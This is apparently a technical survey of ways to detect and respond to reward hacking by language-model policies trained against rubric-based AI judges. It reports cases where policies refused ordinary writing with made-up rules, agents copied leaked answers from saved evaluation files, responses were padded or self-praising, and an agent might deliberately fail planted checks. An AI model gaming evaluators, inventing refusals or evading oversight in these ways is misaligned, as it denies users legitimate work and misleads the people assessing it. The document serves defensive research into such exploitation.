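| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge (100 is perfect) | Did the gold judge's scores expose the exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
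| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on grades alone | 85.1 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | No |

In the first three cases, the policy's training score approached the maximum while the gold judge's score did not keep up, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Policies trained with the last judge kept scoring higher with both that judge and the gold judge, so training looked successful on every curve the team had plotted.

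The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B was refusing ordinary writing requests, citing made-up rules that forbade them and adding a claim that the refusal was correct. All of the more than 100 answers inspected used this strategy. The gold judge's prompt already warned against manipulation, and several further changes aimed at this trick did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so we can't tell from this result whether the trick would work on another developer's model. Still, changing the judge, the prompts and the grading format may not be enough to detect the exploitation.

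The two 4-billion-parameter judges had almost the same agreement with the gold judge, at 85.1 and 85.9, so agreement doesn't explain why only one led to exploitation that the gold judge missed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the gold judge's reasoning. A likely explanation is that the judge trained this way picked up the gold judge's blind spots, so the same trick worked on both.

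A reference judge should therefore come from a different model family than the training judge and should not have supplied that judge's labels, reasoning or rubrics. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS come from different developers, but they were not independent because one had learned from the other.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is only partly independent by this standard, because GPT-5.4 and both of their training judges come from OpenAI. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it misses any case where GPT-5.4 makes the same error as the training judge, even if Gemini and Claude do not. Reporting each panel member's verdicts separately would reveal such cases.

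The curves in Liu and colleagues' experiment did contain one clue. After rising slowly, the gold judge's scores shot up somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. A jump like this may be a real breakthrough, but it is a good reason to read some answers before continuing.

Reading answers takes few resources compared with training. If a policy uses a trick in every answer, a person will see it in the first one. If it uses the trick in only 5% of answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Readers should see the prompts and answers without scores, and the sample should include answers that every judge rated highly.

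## Detecting exploitation without a reference judge

Reference judges are expensive, and a policy can learn to exploit them along with the training judge. Developers can also look for exploitation by checking the policy's probabilities, how scores change after small edits, results on test cases with a known outcome, the scorer's activations and the training log. These checks don't measure quality directly, and they miss different kinds of exploitation.

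### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

In rubric-based training, the judge has the rubric but the policy has only the prompt. A policy that has learned what such rubrics ask for should give much the same answer whether or not it can read the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues measure how far it is from doing so with the *self-internalisation gap*. At each checkpoint, they take four steps:

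1. They put each held-out prompt's criteria into the policy's standing instructions and sample ten answers per prompt. With 300 prompts, that makes 3,000 answers.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer when it has the criteria, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
3. They remove the criteria and calculate the same average for the same answer, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
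4. They subtract the first average from the second and average the result over all answers.

For $N$ prompts and $K$ answers $o_{ij}$ to each, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\big]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy was shown the criteria when it wrote these answers. If the average log-probability per token is −0.95 without the criteria and −0.60 with them, the gap is −0.35, so a typical token is about 70% as probable without the criteria. The gap rises towards zero as the policy learns to follow such rubrics without being shown them. If it stops rising while the training judge's scores keep increasing, the policy is probably raising its scores in some other way.

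In their four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than this correlation, because any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly. In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak training judge, the panel's score peaked in mid-training, and the gap also came closest to zero then before stalling or widening again. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no indication that training should stop earlier. With the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the end of training.

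The gap can therefore serve as a stopping signal. In medical runs with the weak judge, it peaked at the same step as the panel's score for policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps earlier for one with 32 billion. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its maximum, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for the checkpoint with the highest training score. The benefit was modest because the panel's score declined only slightly after its peak. Developers can't recognise a peak until several checkpoints later, so they have to save earlier ones.

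Mahmoud and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap closing. The panel's scores for the answers written with the criteria stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, which suggests the gap didn't close because those answers got worse. Medical answers grew more with the weak judge (4.1 times) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stalled only in the weak judge's runs. This is evidence against the second explanation, that longer answers might contain more predictable boilerplate, which would raise the average log-probability.

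The method takes the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers. The method also depends on how the policy interprets the criteria. If both the policy and the judge count a general remark about side effects as a warning about kidney damage, the gap may close while both are wrong. The method also gives a single number for the whole policy, which doesn't identify the criteria that are going wrong.

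### Changing the form of an answer but not its content

If a policy has learned to use headings and bullet points because they raise the judge's score, removing them should lower the score even though the answer contains the same information. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents a test based on this idea.

For each answer $y$, the *Evaluator Stress Test* generates five versions with a different format and nearly the same length, and five that paraphrase or condense the content but keep the format. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has changed too much. The training judge $J$ then scores them all. Let $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the same for the paraphrased ones. The test statistic is

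$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Akter and colleagues flag an answer if $G$ is above a threshold, which they set at 0.6 using human labels.

In one of their examples, a good summary's score falls by 0.08 when it is reformatted and 0.15 when it is paraphrased, so $G$ is 0.35 and the summary passes. The score of an answer full of repetitive bullet points falls by 0.31 when it is reformatted but rises by 0.12 when it is paraphrased. The formula then gives 1.63, although $G$ is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The ratio is also unreliable when both edits barely change the score. Losses of 0.02 from reformatting and 0.01 from paraphrasing give 0.67, which is high enough to flag a harmless answer. Before flagging an answer, developers should therefore also check that reformatting lowers its score by more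 than the difference between two scorings of the same answer.

Akter and colleagues tested their full system on 1,200 human-labelled instances from four tasks, with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. They report that 74.2% of its alarms were correct (precision), that it found 78.6% of the exploitation (recall), and that it flagged 6.2% of legitimate answers. But the first two figures are identical to those for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, so they can't be the overall average. Another table gives the full system 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall, which is close to the average of the eight. At that precision, more than a quarter of the alarms are false.

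The full system combines three detectors: the perturbation test, a check on how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and a search for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. The second needs human ratings as a reference. The table gives the share of each kind of exploitation that the detectors found.

| Kind of exploitation | Perturbation test | Correlation with human ratings | Full system |
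|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless of the facts | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Without human ratings, the test mainly detects exploitation that relies on formatting. It misses an invented citation, because rewriting a paragraph as a bulleted list leaves the citation in place and the judge still rewards it. The test would probably also miss most of the exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, where the judge gave full credit for incomplete content.

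Akter and colleagues report that the tracker gave warning a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline, but this warning likewise appears to come from the human ratings. In a summarisation run, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth.

The results depend less on which edits are used than on whether they preserve meaning. With three new kinds of edit, F1 (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.734 to 0.709. When reformatted versions failed the checks on meaning, the share of legitimate answers flagged rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. Against attacks designed with full knowledge of the test, precision fell to 65.9%.

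The full system added about 2% to the cost of training. Developers who already suspect a particular trick, such as a final sentence praising the answer, can run a cheaper version by deleting only that feature and scoring the answer again.

### Planting cases that no honest answer can pass

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated loops in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. These loops don't update any weights, as gradient training would, but they can still reward exploitation because they select whatever raises the score.

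In one set of 47 contract-review cases, a reference answer mistakenly required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard opening clause as a fatal compliance violation. No honest review would do that, yet some agents passed all 47 cases. They had found saved results from earlier evaluations in the file system and copied the expected answers. In a clean sandbox, without tools or saved results, the score was 68.1% (32 of 47). Across six sets of cases, agents that could read the saved answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

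Wahi now plants one case in each test set that looks like the others but has a reference answer that honest analysis can't produce. If an agent passes it, developers look for a leak before they trust any of the results. They don't need to know how the agent cheated, so the method can expose ways of getting the answers that nobody has thought of.

The evidence comes from a single-author field report on private systems, and each score comes from one run. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the leak's 15-case effect, because repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case.

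Planted cases miss exploitation that earns credit only on ordinary cases. In another of Wahi's loops, the optimiser learned to fill explanations with terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent became no better at finding defects. Those terms would not have helped it pass an impossible planted case. An agent could also escape detection by recognising the planted case and deliberately failing it.

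For reinforcement learning with rubrics, developers could adapt the idea by adding an impossible criterion to some held-out prompts. For example, a prompt might ask about a medical trial that never took place, with a criterion that requires the trial's correct sample size. The judge would score these answers, but the scores would not count toward the reward. Since judges make mistakes, a few answers might pass even at step 0. A rise in the pass rate from 2% to 20% during training would be strong evidence that the policy had learned to get the judge to pass answers that cannot meet the criterion. Wahi did not test this version.

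### Reading the reward model's activations

The activations (intermediate values) in the layer just before a reward model's score contain more information than the score itself. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses these activations to separate honest responses from ones that exploit the reward model and earn the same reward.

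They train two models while the reward model stays fixed. An attacker learns to write responses that get a high reward without being detected. An auditor, which is a small classifier, learns to tell the attacker's exploits from responses that people preferred. Some of the attacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so Beigi and colleagues select training examples for the auditor by the score

$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

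Here $G$ is the attacker's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the attacker's 3.5, $G$ is 1.5. $C$ is the cosine similarity between two directions in activation space, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and one from the rejected response to the attacker's. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If $C$ is 0.9 in this example, the attacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does, and $S$ is only 0.15. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.2, which suggests that the reward came from something other than what people liked.

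The test used 500 honest and 500 exploiting responses, all with rewards above 0.85.

| Average score | Honest responses | Exploiting responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading only the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The rewards are close partly because Beigi and colleagues chose responses with similar rewards, but the comparison shows that the activations can distinguish responses the reward model scores almost equally. The tasks covered agreeing with mistaken users, padding answers and cheating on programming tests.

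Because $C$ helps select the training examples, the auditor might have learned only to measure that direction. To test this, Beigi and colleagues built a set in which honest responses differed from the preferred direction and exploits followed it. A detector that used only the direction fell from an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The auditor fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it had learned more than the direction.

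Its accuracy in practice is less certain. Beigi and colleagues report error rates between 4.4% and 8.6%. Rates that low imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, so the 0.82 probably comes from a harder test. Even low error rates can produce many false alarms when exploitation is rare. If 50 of 1,000 responses are exploits and the auditor misclassifies 7% of each kind, it will flag about 47 exploits and 67 honest responses. The share of responses flagged at each checkpoint is therefore more useful than any single flag.

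The auditor's performance also depends on which kind of exploit it was trained on. When it was trained on flattery and tested on padding, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77. Between either of these and programming, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62. The auditor can also miss exploits that follow the usual preference direction, for example where annotators preferred confident answers to correct ones. It requires the weights of a fixed reward model, so developers can't use it on judges they can reach only through a provider.

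Beigi and colleagues then multiply each reward by a power of the auditor's confidence that the response is honest. Once a detector affects the reward, the policy can increase its reward by evading the detector as well as by giving up the exploit.

### CHERRL: training runs with a known loophole

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, which makes it hard to test a detector. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, create the loophole themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the response against the rubric and gives it a score $J$. The other checks for a single planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy's reward is

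$$r = J + \alpha b$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main runs. The training program records $J$ and $b$ separately, so the developers know how much of the reward comes from the loophole.

Wang and colleagues chose four features: particular words or phrases, a warm or polite tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each feature in two domains, instruction following and medical conversation. The policy exploited the loophole in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone in instruction following and structure in medical conversation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced those features in those domains, which would fit the earlier finding that a pattern's exposure predicts whether the policy exploits it.

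#### When exploitation begins

They define onset with two measures. The first is the average difference between $r$ and $J$, which equals $\alpha$ times the share of responses that receive the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a difference of 0.10 means a fifth of responses receive it. The second is the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature, as detected by fixed text patterns. Both are averages over five steps.

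Onset is the first step at which both measures reach their thresholds. Wang and colleagues try three thresholds for the first measure (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the second (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They take the most common of the 12 results as the onset and report the earliest and latest as a range. The range covers 4 steps for phrases in medicine, but 142 for structure in instruction following, where the feature spread slowly.

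This definition measures how much the policy uses the loophole, without requiring the rubric score to fall. Evidence of harm comes from separate benchmarks. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3, but the three policies that exploited the bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, the policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4, and the exploiting policies scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Two of those three scored higher than the original model on HealthBench, so comparing them only with the original on that benchmark would have suggested that training had gone well.

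A general benchmark could also be misleading. On Arena-Hard, the instruction-following policy that praised itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share some of the preferences the policies had learned to satisfy.

#### Why some loopholes open sooner

Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and measured whether each feature tended to accompany good answers. They counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5, and calculated the odds ratio

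$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(b\mid \text{success})\,/\,\big(1-P(b\mid \text{success})\big)}{P(b\mid \text{failure})\,/\,\big(1-P(b\mid \text{failure})\big)}$$

If 10% of successful answers and 17% of failures contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (10/90)/(17/83), or 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise is equally common in both groups.

| Run | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
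| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following, structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine, phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instruction following, words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features with higher odds ratios generally led to earlier exploitation. A plausible reason is that training reinforces whatever appears in successful answers, including features that didn't cause the success. A feature found mostly in failures would therefore become rarer at first, and the bonus would have to overcome that decline.

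The pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some runs. But six runs is a small sample, and the two with the lowest ratios both involved self-praise. Something about self-praise that the odds ratio doesn't measure could have delayed them, such as how rarely the original policy praises its own answers.

Once exploitation had begun, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 100% of trials with words, 98.7% with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the three-part structure, which was also the slowest to spread. The structure's share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, regardless of the size of the bonus.

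### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent and tested it on the six exploited runs. The agent receives each response with its prompt, rubric, training step and total reward, but not the separate values of $J$ and $b$. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and counts the suspected feature at several checkpoints. It then narrows the search to the steps where the feature spreads, reads high-scoring responses from around those steps, and estimates when the exploitation began, citing evidence.

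They compared it with a general coding agent that used the same language model and could write its own analysis scripts, and with a monitor that read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals.

| Run | True onset (range) | Detection agent | General coding agent | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instruction following, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
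| Instruction following, structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medicine, phrases | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| Medicine, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| Medicine, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |

The detection agent located an onset in all six runs. Four of its estimates were within the ranges, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. The general coding agent also found exploitation in every run, but its estimates were a total of 80 steps outside the ranges, compared with 11 for the detection agent. The specialised tools and procedure therefore improved the timing more than the detection. Reading a log took about 1.7 million tokens and cost less than five cents at the prices Wang and colleagues paid.

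The agent was less reliable at explaining exploitation than at dating it. It described the exploit in the medical tone run as padding with commentary about the answer. A version based on another model dated the change in the medical self-praise run to within one step but attributed it to a format template. If developers change the judge without first reading the responses that the agent cites, they may repair the wrong thing.

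The agent can also go wrong by searching too little. In a development run with an older model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631, when the feature was already obvious, instead of step 116, when it began to spread. People who read logs by hand can avoid this mistake by first counting the suspected feature at widely spaced checkpoints, then reading closely where the count rises.

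All six test runs contained exploitation, so the tests didn't measure how often the method raises false alarms on clean runs. The planted features were also easy for an agent to count, such as the word "empower" or the closing phrase "feel free". Plausible false claims, each on a different subject, would be much harder to find by counting. Wang and colleagues planted only one feature per run, but a real judge may have many flaws that the policy exploits together.

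### Reasoning traces

Many policies write their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals exploitation directly. In Wahi's contract-review runs, one agent noted the expected answer it had found and wrote, "We will output this exact string." The final answer alone would have looked correct.

The reasoning monitor in CHERRL was much less successful. It missed all three medical runs, and its estimates for the others were off by 18 to 146 steps. A second version, which also received the reward, missed the same three runs and was less accurate on the rest. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on four runs, the monitor's estimates for the same run typically varied by about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the detection agent.

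These results are weaker evidence about reasoning traces than they might appear, because the monitor was also at a disadvantage in other ways. It read only three responses at each of 16 steps, judged each step without reference to the others, and had no tools. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is suspicious only when far more answers end that way than before, and the monitor had no way to count them. A fairer test would give the detection agent the reasoning as well and measure whether its estimates improved.

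A policy can also exploit a judge without reasoning about it. For example, a closing phrase that earns extra reward can become more common during training even if the policy's reasoning never mentions it. An explicit plan to satisfy the judge is therefore strong evidence of exploitation, but the absence of such a plan in the reasoning is only weak evidence against it.

Reasoning traces are more useful as evidence of exploitation if the judge never receives them. If the judge grades the reasoning along with the answer, a policy that states a plan to mislead the judge would lose reward, and training could teach it to follow the plan without stating it. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the final answer and letting a separate monitor read the trace. Some risk remains because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can still change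 the reasoning.

### Choosing a method

The log-reading agent is a sensible place to start because it needs only records that developers should already keep. Impossible cases take almost no effort to add. The self-internalisation gap complements both because it can show a decline even when the exploit has no recognisable wording. A team with a hosted judge can use every method here except the activation auditor.

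| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalisation gap | The policy's probabilities and the rubrics | 3,000 answers per checkpoint, but no judge calls | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| Evaluator Stress Test, without human ratings | The training judge, to score edited answers | Ten extra scores per answer, plus the edits | Exploits that survive reformatting, such as invented citations |
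| Impossible cases | Control over the test set | One case to write per test set | Exploits that work only on ordinary cases |
| Activation auditor | The weights of a fixed reward model | Training an attacker and a classifier | Exploits unlike those it learned from |
| Log-reading agent | Saved responses with their steps, rewards and rubrics | Under five cents per run in CHERRL | Exploits without a repeated, visible pattern |
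| Reasoning monitor | Reasoning traces, preferably ones the scorer doesn't grade | Under one cent per run in CHERRL | Habits that the policy never mentions in its reasoning |

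## Deciding whether to stop, repair or replace the scorer

After an alarm, developers can continue the run, stop it, or change the scorer. A response that suits one cause of the alarm can make things worse if the cause is different. For example, if scores fell because the rubric had just closed a loophole, loosening the rubric may reopen it.

### From signs to a response

| Signs | Likely condition | Confirming test | Response |
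|---|---|---|---|
| The reward jumps or drops where the log records a new scorer version | Planned update | Score the responses from just before the update with both versions | Continue, and compare checkpoints under one version |
| Anchor scores move, but the log records no new version | Unplanned scorer change | Score the anchors twice more with the logged settings | Pause. Restore the old judge, or rescore every checkpoint with the new one |
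| Scores bunch together, but the responses differ in content | Saturation | People compare tied answers without seeing the scores | If the answers are equally good, use harder prompts. If not, sharpen the criteria |
| Scores bunch together, and the responses are nearly identical | Responses have become alike | Measure how much text they share, and read some | If the shared answer is good, change the prompts. If not, go back to a more varied checkpoint and look for an exploit |
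| The training judge's score rises, but a reference judge's score with the same rubric falls | Judge error | People review criteria on which the judges disagree | Stop, go back, and repair or replace the judge |
| Both judges' scores rise, but readers without the rubric prefer earlier answers | Rubric omission | People compare answers blind, without the rubric | Stop, then change the criteria or how they combine |

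Several rows can apply at once. Developers should test the anchors first, because every later comparison depends on knowing which scorer produced the scores. RACE automatically separates groups of similar responses from groups whose responses the rubric fails to distinguish, but someone still has to check whether the similar responses share an exploit.

### Two costly mistakes

A stricter rubric lowers scores immediately, but the policy needs time to adapt. Developers who mistake the drop for a failing model may stop a run that is working or return to a worse checkpoint. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which trains agents on machine-learning engineering tasks, describes a similar drop after a change to the task. Partway through a training stage, the developers cut the agent's turn limit from 80 to 60. More attempts ran out of turns and the reward fell, but the agent soon learned to finish earlier. Its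 held-out score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at the checkpoint they eventually chose. If they had stopped the run when the reward fell, they could have missed this improvement.

The opposite mistake is to treat a higher score after a judge update as progress. Suppose developers replace the judge between two checkpoints and the logged average rises from 0.60 to 0.68. If the new judge gives the older checkpoint 0.71, the policy has lost 0.03 under the same judge, and the switch to a more lenient judge has added 0.11. Stopping a healthy run wastes computation, but releasing the newer checkpoint in this case would give users worse answers.

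Crossed re-scoring exposes both mistakes. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026) uses the same idea to choose a checkpoint. Its rubric changes between rounds of optimisation, so the system freezes the last version and rescores every saved checkpoint with it on held-out documents. If the best checkpoint depends on which version of the rubric is used, a reference judge or human readers should choose.

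### Stopping early and going back

Returning to an earlier checkpoint takes little effort if a good one exists. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger *gold* judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to held-out prompts. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. In science, it peaked at 67.5% and later averaged 50.4%. Going back to the peak checkpoint would have recovered about 3 points in medicine and 17 in science.

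Some runs have no such peak. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on physician-written criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps of medical training with a weighted-sum reward, and ended at 23.8. Developers would have had to stop almost immediately to avoid this decline.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that stops training when the evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulated computing cluster with 200 training jobs, the rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward model and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of all the runs it stopped, 98.3% were exploiting their reward model. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught 38.3% of the exploiting runs.

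The simulation was an easy test of the rule, because healthy runs kept improving until the end. In a run that has levelled off, noise alone can trigger the rule. If the policy stays the same and ten successive evaluations have independent errors, the score will fall twice in a row at least once about 77% of the time. Developers should therefore count only falls larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of one checkpoint.

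The stopping point also depends on which measure is used to choose it. *RecurSE* (2026), which trains rubric judges, chose a stopping point near step 130. Accuracy on a set of hard cases kept rising until step 200, but accuracy on a broader test fell from 95.3% at the chosen point to 89.7% at the end.

A checkpoint chosen for its high score tends to look better than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, picked the best of ten checkpoints from a 50-step run. It scored 0.039 above the original model on the prompts used to choose it. Its lead was 0.023 when a different judge scored fresh answers, which is small enough to be due to chance. Developers should choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

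### Using a stronger judge

A stronger judge can correct a weaker judge's errors but not a gap in the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong training judge showed.

Price is the usual obstacle to training with a better judge. Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per input token for the gold judge as for the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks. A small run may still be affordable. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging, so a judge at 20 times the price would have cost them about $240.

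Adding more judges is less promising. In tests on chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that using three or five votes from their best judge instead of one raised agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points and took three to five times as many calls. A panel from three model families agreed with the labels less often than its best member alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) averaged the scores of four judges during training, but the policy still learned to produce stock reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

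### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout randomly removes some of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three, without changing the judge or the criteria themselves. It removes the same ones for every response in a group so that their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls and developers can keep logging the full score.

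Yang and colleagues track two signs of exploitation. The *proxy–gold gap* is the proxy–reference gap with the gold judge as the reference. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts but the gold judge rejects. The table gives averages, as percentages, over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: gold score | Gap | Overclaim | Science: gold score | Gap | Overclaim |
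|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| About 60% | 27.7 | 42.6 | 37.8 | not run | not run | not run |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Even the best late averages are below the peaks of the runs without dropout (31.2% and 67.5%), so a team that can recognise the peak gains more by stopping there. Dropout is more useful for a team that can't run frequent gold-judge checks.

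The mathematics suggests why the decline continues. Let $u_i$ be the number of rubric points by which response $i$ beats its group's average, and let $c_k$ be the part of that lead that comes from criterion $k$. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the lead that remains has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

Suppose one response leads by 3 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three. With $f = 0.5$, both keep an average lead of 1.5, but the standard deviation of the lead is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow trick less reliable without lowering its average relative to other rewards. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates it.

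Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria are near-copies, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. *Block dropout* removes them together, and in the reported comparisons it raised the gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. A method that instead gave more weight to criteria on which responses differed scored 27.0% in medicine, worse than no intervention.

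Nearly all these results come from single runs, and the one repeated experiment gave inconsistent results. With a 4-billion-parameter medical policy, dropping half the criteria gave 26.2% in one run but 23.1% in the repeat, against 23.2% without dropout. Which of block and ordinary dropout scored higher also changed between the two pairs of runs.

Dropout can remove an essential safety criterion as easily as a trivial one. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but did not test the exemption.

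### Grouping criteria that must hold together

Developers can also keep the criteria and change how they combine. *ProRubric*, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, sorts a checklist into two to five *protocol-level* dimensions, which follow the stages of a task. In a medical consultation, one might cover ruling out an emergency and another deciding where to send the patient. Each dimension earns its weight only if the response meets all its criteria. A failure clause, such as one about delaying urgent care, can remove that credit whatever else the response contains. Without the failure clauses, the reward is

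$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight.

In the earlier medical rubric with four criteria, a weighted sum gave two responses the same score of 0.66. The first omitted only the essential advice, while the second gave that advice and avoided the pitfall but missed the other two criteria. If the essential advice and the pitfall are grouped into one dimension and the other two criteria into another, the first response's score drops to 0.34 and the second's stays at 0.66.

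The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter medical policy, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward | Physician-written criteria | Criteria of the kind used in training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
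| All criteria in one dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Changing the aggregation recovered part of the loss, while shorter answers and new weights recovered almost none. Asking for one overall grade is worth trying first because it worked as well as ProRubric in medicine and needs no grouping. But in science it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The drawback of using a single dimension is that about two thirds of groups received equal rewards.

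ProRubric is only a partial repair. It still sums the scores for its dimensions, so extra material still raises the total, and the trained policy's answers were more than three times as long as the original model's. When judges compared the two models' answers without a rubric, one preferred the trained policy's in about 67% of decided pairs, while another preferred the original model's in 80%.

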